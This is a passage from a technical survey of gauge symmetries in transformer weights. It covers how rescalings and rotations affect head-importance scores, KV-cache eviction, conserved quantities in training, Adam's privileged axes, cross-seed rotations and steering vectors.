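Kim compared raw gradients with three alternatives in the same 66 tests.

| Score for a head | Head transformations that leave it unchanged | Median top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient norm | Rotations | 0.333 |
| Change in the logits after deleting the head | All | 1.000 |
| Weight norm times gradient norm, combined over the head's matrices | Scales and rotations | 1.000 |
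| Gradient norm after balancing the paired weight norms | Scales and rotations | 1.000 |

The alternatives reached full overlap in every test. For the last two, this result confirms little beyond the algebra, because the tests changed only scales, which these scores cancel by construction. A general M would change both scores. Deleting heads is the most reliable method, but it needs a separate run of the model for each head. The product of norms needs only the gradients already computed for the raw score.

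Balancing also made the two copies choose identical heads in all 14 whole-model tests, but that doesn't mean the choices were good. In the four-round experiment, the balanced model ended at 88.24%, below both the published weights and a strongly rescaled copy, which reached 89.95%. In the ELECTRA case, the original query and key norms were nearly equal, so balancing would probably leave the ranking of heads much the same as in the original file.

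For a general M, Kim derives another score from the same gradients. Let D_Q and D_K be the gradients for W_Q and W_K, and let S_Q = W_Q W_Q^T, S_K = W_K W_K^T and Ψ = D_K W_K^T. The squared score is

tr(S_Q^(-1) D_K D_K^T) + tr(S_K^(-1) D_Q D_Q^T) − tr(S_K^(-1) Ψ^T S_Q^(-1) Ψ).

The score measures how steeply the loss changes as the QK matrix moves among matrices of the same rank. In the network abx with loss L(ab), each of the three terms equals L′(ab)², so the squared score is also L′(ab)² and doesn't depend on how the product is split between a and b. The derivation assumes that the loss depends on the two matrices only through their product, so it covers the value-output side of a rotary head but not the query-key side.

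No such score can rank the individual coordinates inside a head, because those coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose W_O and W_V are both the 2 by 2 identity. Deleting coordinate 1 removes a matrix of norm 1 from the OV matrix. The OV matrix is the same if W_O has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and W_V has rows (1, −10) and (0, 1), but deleting coordinate 1 now removes the matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 0), whose norm is about 10. Kim proves that the norm of the removed part can take any value at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of the OV matrix.

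The same problem affects low-rank adapters, which store a weight update as a product of two thin matrices. In six trained adapters, rescaling these matrices changed which coordinates had the smallest gradients, but the effect on accuracy was small. After a quarter of the coordinates were deleted, the median accuracy gap between differently scaled copies of an adapter was 0.34 points on SST-2 and zero on MRPC.

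### Stating which changes should not matter

Before running the test, one has to decide which transformations a measurement should survive. Yao and colleagues argue that claims about activations often leave this unstated. Their main target is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. They ask researchers to specify four things:

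- the group of changes that count as mere redescriptions;
- the kind of object under study, such as a vector, a line or a subspace, and how it transforms;
- the procedure that computes the object;
- the statement made about it.

The measurement procedure must be equivariant under a group of coordinate changes, and every change in the group must leave the truth of the statement based on the measurement unchanged. The group must include every coordinate change that a gauge transformation of the weights can produce in the activations being measured.

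This minimum group depends on where the vectors are read. Changing the coordinates inside a head does not affect the stream, where the gauge group contains only rotations, reflections and an overall scale. Cosines between stream vectors are therefore invariant under the minimum group. At the keys of a plain head, the group is GL(d_h), and no fixed inner product is invariant, since M = I/c multiplies every key by c and every inner product of keys by c².

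Yao and colleagues acknowledge that one can always satisfy the equivariance and invariance conditions by choosing a small enough group, so they judge a claim by the largest group under which it holds. Some of their criticisms use a larger group than the architecture requires. One example concerns the cosine between a steering vector, which is added to activations, and the weights of a linear probe, which reads a concept from activations through an inner product. An invertible change of coordinates A turns the steering vector v into Av and the probe weights w into A^(-T)w, which generally changes the cosine between them. The residual stream's gauge group leaves this cosine unchanged. The objection matters to someone who wants the claim to hold under any invertible linear change of coordinates, but it doesn't show that the cosine varies between equivalent sets of weights.

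### A rule that keeps different tokens in equivalent models

Key vectors are a clearer case, because the architecture itself makes their cosines arbitrary. In *KeyDiff*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for limiting the memory that a model uses on long texts. They had observed that keys unlike the others tend to receive high attention. The model reads the text in blocks of 128 tokens. After each block, every head averages its stored keys and keeps those with the lowest cosine to this average, up to a fixed budget. With room for 8,192 tokens, two Llama models lost at most 0.04% of their accuracy on LongBench compared with storing everything.

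Suppose a rotary head with two planes has three stored keys but room for only two. Doubling every key's component in plane 2 and halving every query's component in that plane leaves all attention scores unchanged.

| Key | Original | Cosine with average | Plane 2 doubled | Cosine with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.83 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0.55 | (0, 0, 6, 0) | 0.80 |
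| 3 | (−1, 0, −1, 0) | −0.98 | (−1, 0, −2, 0) | −0.98 |

The original model deletes key 1 and the equivalent copy deletes key 2. Their outputs were identical before the deletion but can differ after it. Rotating the planes or scaling the whole head would not have revealed the problem, because neither changes a cosine.

Yao and colleagues object to explaining the benchmark results by the geometry of keys and queries, because the same model can be stored with different weights that have a different geometry. They do not dispute the results themselves. Their argument is mathematical and they report no experiment, so it is unknown how often the rule would choose differently on copies of a real model.

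Their alternative measures the distance between two keys by

d(k_1, k_2)² = (k_1 − k_2)^T Ω (k_1 − k_2),

where Ω is the average of qq^T over the head's queries. Under a head transformation Ω becomes MΩM^T and the difference between the keys becomes M^(-T)(k_1 − k_2), so d stays the same. If Ω is a multiple of the identity, d is proportional to the ordinary distance between keys, which orders pairs of keys as the cosine does when all keys have the same length. The formula compares keys only, so two tokens with identical keys have distance zero even if their values differ and deleting one of them would change the head's output.

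## What training does to the free coordinates

The gauge group determines which weight settings compute the same function, but not which of them training reaches. Suppose the network abx learns the function 6x by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With p = ab and loss L(p), the weights follow da/dt = −bL′(p) and db/dt = −aL′(p). Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2abL′(p), so a² − b² stays constant. The starting weights therefore determine which point on the hyperbola ab = 6 training reaches.

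| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.24) | −5 | (2, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2.45, 2.45) |
| (5, 0) | 25 | (5.14, 1.17) |

Equivalent weights also train at different speeds. The product p = ab changes at the rate −(a² + b²)L′(p), which is −13L′(p) at (2, 3) and about −40,000L′(p) at (200, 0.03). These two copies generally stop computing the same function if they are trained further on new data.

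### What gradient flow conserves in a head

Take a head whose loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through the QK matrix, and let G be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of W_Q^T W_K. By the chain rule, the gradient is W_K G^T for W_Q and W_Q G for W_K. Under gradient flow,

d/dt (W_Q W_Q^T) = −W_K G^T W_Q^T − W_Q G W_K^T,

d/dt (W_K W_K^T) = −W_Q G W_K^T − W_K G^T W_Q^T.

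The right-hand sides are equal, so the matrix D = W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T stays constant. D is symmetric, so with d_h = 64 it has 2,080 independent entries, all of them conserved. The remaining 2,016 dimensions of GL(64), the rotations, have no corresponding conserved quantities.

A small gauge transformation M = I + εX moves the weights in the direction (XW_Q, −X^T W_K). The loss doesn't change along a gauge orbit, so its gradient is perpendicular to this direction. If the direction is the gradient of some function h, then h stays constant under gradient flow. For symmetric X, the function h = ½ tr(XD) has this gradient. For antisymmetric X, which generates rotations, no such function exists, because the direction circles around like the arrows (−y, x) in the plane, and a function that increased all the way around a circle could not return to its starting value.

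Nguyen and Montúfar prove more generally that, under regularity conditions, a model has at least as many independent symmetry directions as conserved quantities, and each conserved quantity comes from a symmetry. Noether's theorem in physics instead gives a conserved quantity for every continuous symmetry of a suitable system. For attention without rotary positions, they show that D and W_V W_V^T − W_O^T W_O of each head form a complete list of conserved quantities near any weights with full rank and distinct QK matrices. When several heads share keys, the sum of W_Q W_Q^T over the group replaces the single W_Q W_Q^T term.

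The same reasoning applies to rotary heads and ReLU neurons. In a rotary head, the only free stretch is one scale per plane, so gradient flow conserves the squared norm of each plane's two query rows minus that of its two key rows. With d_h = 64, this gives 32 conserved numbers. For a ReLU neuron, gradient flow conserves |w|² + b² − |v|². The neuron with w = (3, 4), b = −10 and v = (2, −1) has the value 120, while its equivalent copy with w and b scaled by 0.1 and v scaled by 10 has −498.75, so gradient flow can't turn either into the other.

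The conserved quantities only partly determine where training ends. Nguyen and Montúfar analyze a linear network whose two 2 by 2 factors must multiply to αI. The initial value of the conserved matrix determines the singular values of both factors at the end of training, but a one-parameter family of endpoints is still possible.

Real training takes finite steps. In abx, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²L′(p)², so the error per step is second order in η. To see how much this matters in practice, Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer character-level language model on Shakespeare's text for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without weight decay. For comparison, they tracked the sum W_Q W_Q^T + W_K W_K^T, which need not stay constant. On the query-key side, the corresponding differences drifted much less than the sums. On the value-output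 side, this held in two of the layers only for the first 5,000 steps.

### Weight decay and the smallest weights on an orbit

Weight decay adds (κ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) to the loss, where κ sets its strength. This adds −κW_Q and −κW_K to the rates of change, so

dD/dt = −2κD,

and D shrinks to zero exponentially. At a learning rate of 0.01 and κ = 0.01, it halves about every 3,500 steps.

D is zero exactly where the sum of squared weights is smallest on the orbit. Under the small transformation M = I + εX, this sum changes at the rate 2 tr(XD), which vanishes for every X only if D = 0. As noted for balanced factors, the minimum is twice the sum of the singular values of the QK matrix. For abx this is the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|, and the general proof takes three steps:

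1. Write W_Q^T W_K = U S V^T. The sum of the singular values is tr(U^T W_Q^T W_K V), the inner product of the matrices W_Q U and W_K V.
2. An inner product is at most the product of the norms. Since U and V have orthonormal columns, ‖W_Q U‖ ≤ ‖W_Q‖ and ‖W_K V‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖.
3. The product ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ is at most ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²). So the sum of squares is at least twice the sum of the singular values, and the balanced factors S^(1/2) U^T and S^(1/2) V^T reach this bound.

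*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits the geometric fact to Kempf and Ness (1979) and the singular-value formula to Srebro and colleagues (2004).

Weight decay therefore changes the function as well as the coordinates. At the balanced point, the penalty equals κ times the sum of the QK matrix's singular values, which favours low rank. For the model abx with loss ½(ab − c)² and c > 0, weight decay moves the minimum from ab = c to ab = c − κ if c > κ, and to ab = 0 otherwise.

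Li and colleagues show that if the two factors have different learning rates, the exponential law fails under the usual form of weight decay, although the weights still end up balanced. The law also doesn't describe AdamW, a widely used optimizer. Kim's finding that paired query and key norms are nearly equal in public models is therefore weak evidence that decay balanced them. W_Q and W_K usually start as random matrices of the same scale, so their norms are already nearly equal before training.

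Low-rank adapters start far from balance. In an adapter's update BA, B usually starts at zero so that the model is unchanged at first. If A were balanced with B, it would also be zero, so both gradients would vanish and training could not begin.

### Adam and the choice of axes

If we rotate a head's coordinates at the start of plain gradient descent, its weight matrices stay rotated in the same way throughout training, and the model computes the same function at every step as it would have without the rotation. Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models, doesn't have this property. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry.

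For example, suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Adam's first step is −η(1, 1), where η is the learning rate. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is −η(1, 0), which is −η(0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates, so both its direction and its length have changed. Adam also breaks the conservation law more strongly than gradient descent. If its first step raises a and b by η each, a² − b² changes by 2η(a − b), which is of first order in η.

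For each optimizer, Li and colleagues prove which changes to the r internal coordinates of a rank-r adapter carry through training, meaning that training from the changed weights gives the original path with the same change applied.

| Update rule | Changes it respects |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Rotations and reflections |
| Adam and AdamW | Reorderings and sign flips |
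| Scaled gradient descent, undamped | Every invertible matrix |
| Scaled gradient descent, damped | Rotations and reflections |
| Damped scaled gradient descent inside Adam | Reorderings and sign flips |
| LoRA-RITE | Every invertible matrix |

Scaled gradient descent multiplies each factor's gradient by an inverse matrix computed from the other factor, which cancels the effect of any change of coordinates. The inverse doesn't exist when B = 0, so practical versions add a small multiple of the identity before inverting, which leaves the method invariant only to rotations. LoRA-RITE is an Adam-like method designed not to depend on the factorization.

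The theorem covers fixed learning rates shared by all r coordinates, and adapter factors of full rank. Li and colleagues wrote the report with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 and had other AI models check the proofs, so it deserves more caution than a peer-reviewed result. The part about Adam is easy to verify by hand, however. Reordering entries or flipping their signs has the same effect before Adam's entrywise update as after it, while rotating them generally does not. In their numerical test, Adam runs from two starting matrices A that differed by a signed permutation matched to about 10^(−16), while runs from rotated starts gave clearly different weights.

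Two adapters that start out computing the same function can thus compute different functions after training with Adam. The argument about entrywise scaling also applies to the coordinates inside a head and to the residual stream, but the theorem does not.

### Why some residual coordinates become special

Tim Dettmers observed that a few coordinates of a trained transformer's residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is surprising given the rotation freedom, because a feature represented along a random direction would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) is an early and careful study of the cause. In a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280, it found 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6 in a typical layer.

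To avoid depending on a cutoff, they measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. They treated the d coordinates of each token's vector as samples from a distribution and averaged the kurtosis over many tokens. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates are Gaussian, which gives a kurtosis of 3. A few large coordinates raise it sharply. For example, a vector with 1,279 entries of ±1 and one entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 73.

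The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis above 3 shows that the coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because the features could be Gaussian.

They then tested two explanations. The first was LayerNorm, so they trained a model whose normalization has one learned scale and no mean subtraction, which means it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed, which rules out LayerNorm as the cause.

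The other candidate was floating-point arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so a model might benefit from putting large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, by far less than training with a different random seed would. That test covers only inference, so they also trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

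| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the MLPs read |
|---|---|---|
| No rotations | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One rotation shared by all layers | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without rotations |
| A separate rotation for every read and write | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

All three models reached essentially the same loss, so transformers don't need special coordinates to work well. In the model with a shared rotation, special coordinates appeared where the layers compute but not in the residual stream. Both are subject to the same rounding, so this is strong evidence against the precision explanation. The model with separate rotations shows that the effect builds up when many layers use the same coordinates.

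Adam fits this pattern because it rescales gradients in the coordinates used to store the weights. Elhage and colleagues conclude only provisionally that Adam is the cause, and their experiments don't include a run with a different optimizer. A symmetry argument supports their conclusion. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every rotated coordinate system, the normalization has a single scale, and the optimizer respects rotations, then the trained weights and any rotated version of them are equally likely, so no axis can be special on average. Special axes therefore require something in the training procedure that breaks this symmetry, as Adam does.

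Muon offers a way to test this. It sets the singular values of a matrix's accumulated gradient to 1 and keeps the singular vectors. Rotating the stream by G changes an accumulated gradient U S V^T to GU S V^T, and Muon's update changes from UV^T to GUV^T, so the update rotates with the stream. If Adam is the cause, a model whose matrices are all trained with Muon, including the embeddings, should have a kurtosis near 3. Riemannion, an adapter optimizer that Li and colleagues describe, applies a Muon step to the product BA itself, so without weight decay its training path doesn't depend on how BA is split into factors.

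### Directions that matter because of the output

In a forum post about experiments on larger models, Guda argues for another kind of privileged direction. The reference direction for each prompt is the row of W_U for the token the model predicts. Across the models tested, it lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most between prompts. Two random directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so the prediction direction is somewhat closer to the main axes of variation than a random direction would be.

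Guda then removed the prediction direction and looked at the strongest remaining directions of variation. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the effective number of these directions averaged about four on a set of 224 short questions, regardless of the stream's width. Applying a random rotation within the subspace they span at every step of text generation changed the output after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 22.86 tokens for a random subspace. The random subspace carries much less variation, so this doesn't show that defining the subspace relative to the prediction matters. A fairer comparison would rotate the strongest directions of variation without first removing the prediction direction.

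Unlike the coordinates that Adam singles out, these directions don't depend on the choice of basis. Guda's measurements depend on angles, which a rotation of the stream preserves, so they would give the same result on any equivalent copy of the model. Kurtosis measurements would change, since a single random rotation removes the effect they detect.

### How nine training runs differ

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m (d = 512) that differ in their random seeds. For each pair, McCann ran the same text through both models and found the rotation R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's.

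The comparison used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of dictionary directions. An autoencoder trained on one seed failed on the others, with explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. Rotating the other seed's activations by R raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

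That recovery mostly shows that the rotation matched the covariance of the activations. In a companion experiment on a tiny transformer trained on nested brackets, an autoencoder also reached 0.94 to 0.98 on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Individual features agreed less well. In Pythia, the correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds averaged 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The models also compute somewhat different functions, so R is not a gauge transformation between them.

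McCann concludes that R is a uniformly random rotation because its distance from the identity averages 31.99, close to the predicted √(2 × 512) = 32, and its eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle as a random rotation's would be. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R, the distance only shows that the trace of R is close to zero. A relabeling that moves all 512 coordinates in one cycle would pass both tests, because its trace is zero and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. The high p-values don't support the conclusion either, because the test assumes independent samples and the eigenvalues of a rotation are not independent.

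The distance from R to the nearest permutation is more informative. It was 29.6, so R is far from a relabeling of coordinates. McCann attributes the small drop from 32.0 to the search over permutations, which finds some chance matches in any matrix. A rough calculation suggests chance doesn't explain the whole drop. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry in a row averages about 0.134, so the nearest permutation should be at least 29.8 away. A few coordinates that match one-to-one between seeds would account for the difference, but McCann doesn't test this.

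### Steering vectors moved between seeds

McCann built three steering vectors from one Pythia seed. Each was the difference between the average activations on two groups of 20 sentences, such as positive and negative ones. Adding these vectors unchanged to the other seeds altered the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as adding them to the original model.

McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction. The vectors disturbed the other models more strongly, but this doesn't show that they had the opposite effect. The paper's abstract claims that the fitted rotation lets steering vectors transfer, but the experiments move the vectors without rotating them, so that claim is untested. The results do support the warning against copying a steering vector between seeds.

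Four seeds of the bracket model were trained with input and output weights copied from a fifth seed and kept frozen. A vector that shifted the predicted nesting depth worked equally well in the other seeds. A second vector, which suppressed the signal for invalid sequences, had to be added at about four times the strength. Shared output weights fix some directions of the residual stream, which would explain why the first vector transferred without a rotation.

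### Random rotations and special coordinates together

A random-looking rotation between seeds is consistent with the finding that some coordinates are special within each model. Elhage and colleagues found outliers in about 2% to 5% of the coordinates of a typical layer in their model. If the remaining features point in arbitrary directions, a rotation fitted to all coordinates will look almost random, even if the outlier coordinates of two models correspond. R would be close to a signed permutation only if every feature lay along its own axis in both models, and the distance of 29.6 rules that out.

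Results on merging support the same conclusion, since Theus and colleagues reached a much lower loss barrier by rotating the residual stream than by permuting its coordinates. Permutations may recover some real correspondence between coordinates, but recovering most of what they miss requires a rotation.

Coordinates also change within one training run. McCann compared one layer of one Pythia seed after 3,000 and 143,000 steps. An autoencoder trained on the early checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the late one, and 0.73 after a fitted rotation. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, the same as for a rotation that turns every plane by about 44 degrees. The gradient of the loss has no component along the orbits, but Wang and Wang's second kind of curvature shows that a path with this property can still end at rotated weights. Adam's steps can also have a component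 along the orbits. With one seed and one layer, the comparison can't separate these effects from changes in what the model has learned.

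## Are invariants the only weight quantities worth explaining?

Coordinates that differ between training runs, and that turn during a single run, seem a poor basis for explaining a model. Some researchers draw the stronger conclusion that only invariant quantities can carry an explanation based on weights. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of what a network computes should hold for every weight setting that computes it.
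2. A gauge-dependent statement is true of some of these settings and false of others.
3. So a gauge-dependent statement explains a particular file of weights, and not the function.

Yao and colleagues prove a version of this for activations. They conclude that a claim "is not a property of the model function" if a function-preserving change of the weights changes whether the claim is true. This is almost a definition, so it is hard to dispute. Elhage and colleagues made the more practical choice of analyzing the QK and OV matrices instead of queries, keys and values. Bento calls the QK matrix a "basis-independent observable", using the physicists' word for something one can measure. Bushnaq and colleagues predict that a description unaffected by redundant parameters is "likely to be more interpretable", because those parameters hide the structure that matters. One can accept Yao and colleagues'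 proposition and still doubt this prediction.

The argument rules out some popular measurements. Researchers often compare how a network represents two inputs by taking inner products of the hidden activations, which gives a representational similarity matrix. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that one can build an equivalent network in which the features contribute to this matrix with any chosen positive weights. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons have activations (1, 2) on one input and (1, 0) on another. The cosine between these vectors is 0.45. Rescaling the second neuron by 0.1 raises it to 0.98, and rescaling by 10 lowers it to 0.05. The layer's output stays the same if the neuron's outgoing weights are divided by the same factor, so the measured similarity depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights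 is used.

### Statements about pairs

The argument would exclude too much if it ruled out every number that changes along an orbit. Suppose a head writes along (2, −1) and a later neuron reads along (3, 1). Rotating the residual stream changes both vectors but not their inner product, so it remains true that the head writes a direction this neuron reads, even though the head no longer writes along (2, −1).

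Steering vectors work the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a layer whose activations h become Ah for an invertible matrix A, while the next weight matrix W becomes WA^(-1). If the steering vector v becomes Av, then

WA^(-1)(Ah + αAv) = W(h + αv),

so steering with strength α has the same effect as before. A claim about what v does is therefore a claim about v together with a set of weights, and it holds for every equivalent pair.

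However, we need to know how each object changes. Yao and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who extracted a vector associated with refusing requests. They added the vector to activations, which depends on its length, and also removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on the line it spans. If the residual stream doubles in scale, the added vector must double too, but the removal needs no adjustment. Both experiments give the same result on every equivalent copy of the model. Yao and colleagues object only to citing them together as evidence for one "refusal direction", since a vector and a line are different objects.

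The truth of the statement therefore has to stay the same, though the individual numbers in it may change. Standard coordinates are also a legitimate shorthand, since a claim about an entry in a fully standardized weight matrix is a claim about the whole orbit. If the standardization rule leaves the signs of rows free, whether an entry is positive is still arbitrary, but whether two entries in the same row have the same sign is not.

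Imposing the standard during training, however, can affect how well the network performs. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) does this for neuron rescaling. In its small regression experiment, weak gauge fixing left performance essentially unchanged, but strong gauge fixing could increase the validation error. For the network abx, every function the network can represent has weights at which a penalty such as (a² − b²)² is zero. The penalty therefore doesn't change the best loss the network can reach, but it does change the path that training takes.

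### Questions about the file itself

Some questions depend on the particular weights stored in a file. In the model abx, the settings (2, 3), (√6, √6) and (200, 0.03) for (a, b) all compute 6x, but after the weights are rounded to whole numbers to save space, they compute 6x, 4x and zero. An invariant has the same value for all three settings, so it can't predict which result rounding will give. The effects of further training and of pruning by gradient size also depend on the particular weights, and such pruning gave Kim's two equivalent ELECTRA copies very different accuracies.

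Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, gives a general form of this objection. Two networks that compute the same function may behave differently under further training. For example, inserting a block that acts as the identity leaves a transformer's predictions unchanged but adds parameters that training can change. Rosario Freytes concludes that the right standard of equivalence depends on the question one is asking.

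Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained checkpoint is a fact about that checkpoint. They attribute it to both the weights and the training procedure, and they ask for evidence that it is stable across seeds and training runs before anyone generalizes it. Someone compressing a single released model doesn't need that evidence, because they aren't generalizing.

Even these facts can be described as properties of the weights paired with an optimizer or a rounding grid. Gradient descent from (a, b) = (2, 3) and gradient descent from (200, 0.03), both with learning rate η, generally take the product ab along different paths. But if the second run uses a learning rate of 10,000η for a and η/10,000 for b, the two runs have the same product at every step. Training depends on where the weights lie relative to the optimizer's coordinates, just as rounding damage depends on where they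 lie relative to the rounding grid.

### Function and mechanism

Another objection concerns the first step. Interpretability researchers usually want to know how a network computes its output, and two networks can compute the same function in different ways. An explanation of one therefore need not fit the other.

This objection justifies less than it might seem to. Rosario Freytes studies computations cut at an intermediate state, keeping track of what produces the state and what receives it. Freytes treats an invertible change of that state, with matching changes on both sides, as a different presentation of the same cut. Gauge transformations inside a head or an MLP are changes of this kind. They don't change which tokens the head attends to, what vector it writes, or which inputs activate each neuron. A researcher interested in mechanisms therefore has no more use for the resulting differences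 in the weights than one interested only in the function.

The two researchers do disagree about weight settings on different orbits. In an earlier example, a pair of heads could have the OV matrices 3B and 4B, or 100B and −93B, and compute the same function. The individual OV matrices are gauge-invariant, so "the first head writes with 3B" is an acceptable statement about the mechanism. It can't be part of an explanation of the function, because other weights compute that function with a different first head. Step 1 is therefore stricter than gauge invariance. For a single layer with typical weights, the two criteria are equivalent, because each function has only one orbit by Tran and colleagues' theorem.

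The only gauge freedom in a GELU layer's neurons is their order, so "this neuron responds to French text" holds in every equivalent copy of the model, whatever the neuron's index. Coordinate 17 of the residual stream, by contrast, is a gauge choice in a model with untied embeddings and absorbable gains, even where Adam has made it unusually large. Gauge freedom therefore gives no reason to avoid neurons, and whether they are good units of explanation is an empirical question. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but needlessly long and full of neurons that play several unrelated roles.

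### Which transformations count

The transformations allowed so far keep the architecture fixed. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) allows one more. The paper studies how language models make a hidden quantity reportable, using a matrix J_l, the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream after layer l. Mazaheri observes that for any positive numbers a_l, some network computes the same function with its stream multiplied by a_l after layer l. This multiplies J_l by a_L/a_l, where L is the last layer, so the size of J_l supports no claim about the model. The token ranking read from J_l does not change, because the model's final normalization removes the factor.

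Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onward. No logit changed by more than 1.4 × 10^(-5), while the average diagonal entry of J_l doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as predicted. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic because accumulated rounding in a 16-bit format produced a drift of about 3%.

The rescaled network multiplies the whole stream, skip connection included, by a_l/a_(l−1) after each layer. An ordinary transformer has no parameter for this, and Mazaheri says the result is not the same architecture. Counting the rescaled network as equivalent to the original makes more quantities arbitrary. In an ordinary transformer, the ratio between the sizes of the OV matrices in layers 30 and 2 is invariant, because only one overall scale is free. With a separate scale at each depth, that ratio can take any positive value. Van Nierop's matrices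 on the skip connections similarly make directions at different layers arbitrary relative to each other, so one can no longer compare vectors at layers 5 and 20 by their coordinates.

The ratio between layers becomes invariant again if one multiplies the size of each OV matrix by all the later skip multipliers. Each layer's write matrices change by a factor of a_(l−1), and the later skip connections change the written vector by a further factor of a_L/a_(l−1), so the total change is a_L for every layer. In an ordinary transformer the multipliers are all one, and the corrected ratio is the familiar one. The ordinary comparison is therefore still meaningful under the extended family, but the family identifies formulas that are correct only when the skip connection multiplies by one, which matters when comparing an ordinary model with one that rescales its stream.

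One can also enlarge the set of transformations to include data-dependent symmetries, as *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) does in its definition of equivalent weights. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a typical case, two ReLU neurons that always fire together on the training data. Suppose their input weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their output weights are v_1 and v_2, and both input coordinates are positive throughout the data. Changing the input weights to (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the output weights to v_1 and v_2 − v_1 leaves the combined output unchanged on all the training data. At (3, 5), for example, both versions output 3v_1 + 5v_2. At (−1, 2), which is outside the data, the original outputs 2v_2 and the new version outputs 2v_2 − v_1.

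Whether the first neuron detects the first coordinate or the sum of the two does not affect the output on inputs like the training data. On unusual inputs it does, so anyone who wants to predict behaviour there needs to treat the two networks as different. Training can settle some of these cases. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay pushes weights toward zero if they read directions that the activations never use in training, so the trained network tends to ignore those directions when they do appear.

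### Invariant and still unreadable

The prediction that invariant descriptions are easier to read has some mathematical support. Suppose the activations of three neurons satisfy f_3 = f_1 + f_2 on all the data. A later neuron with weights (w_1, w_2, w_3) on these activations would get the same input with weights (w_1 + w_3, w_2 + w_3, 0), which removes one connection. Bushnaq and colleagues extend this to whole ReLU networks without attention. For every free direction that comes from dependent activations or from neurons firing together, their construction removes at least one connection between adjacent layers.

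However, the construction is a form of gauge fixing, and the choice of which connections to remove is arbitrary. Solving for f_1 instead of f_3 would have removed the connection to the first neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues also find the procedure cumbersome when the dependence is only approximate, as it is in real models.

The number of zeros that gauge fixing guarantees depends on the number of free directions. The known exact freedoms of GPT-2 small amount to about 1.1% of its weights, so fixing them all leaves nearly as many numbers to interpret as before. One particular rotation of the stream might make many entries small at once, because a rotation mixes all of them, but that would be a discovery about the trained model and doesn't follow from the counting argument. Even a fully invariant QK matrix is a large table of numbers. Most of the difficulty of reading weights must have other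 causes, such as neurons with several roles or computations spread over several heads.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to address this difficulty by splitting a network's weights into parts, few of which matter for any one input. It is a good test of the argument because its output is a list of weight matrices, which change under gauge transformations.

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach. They write the full set of weights as a sum of components and train the components with three losses:

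- Faithfulness is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality requires the few components with the highest attributions on an input to reproduce the network's output there.
- Simplicity penalizes components whose matrices have high rank.

They stress that faithfulness to the weights is stricter than faithfulness to behaviour, since different weights can behave identically. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method use less compute by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, W ≈ u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T + ... A small network predicts how important each piece u_c v_c^T is on a given input from the inner product of v_c with the vector that W receives. Training multiplies each piece by a random factor between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same.

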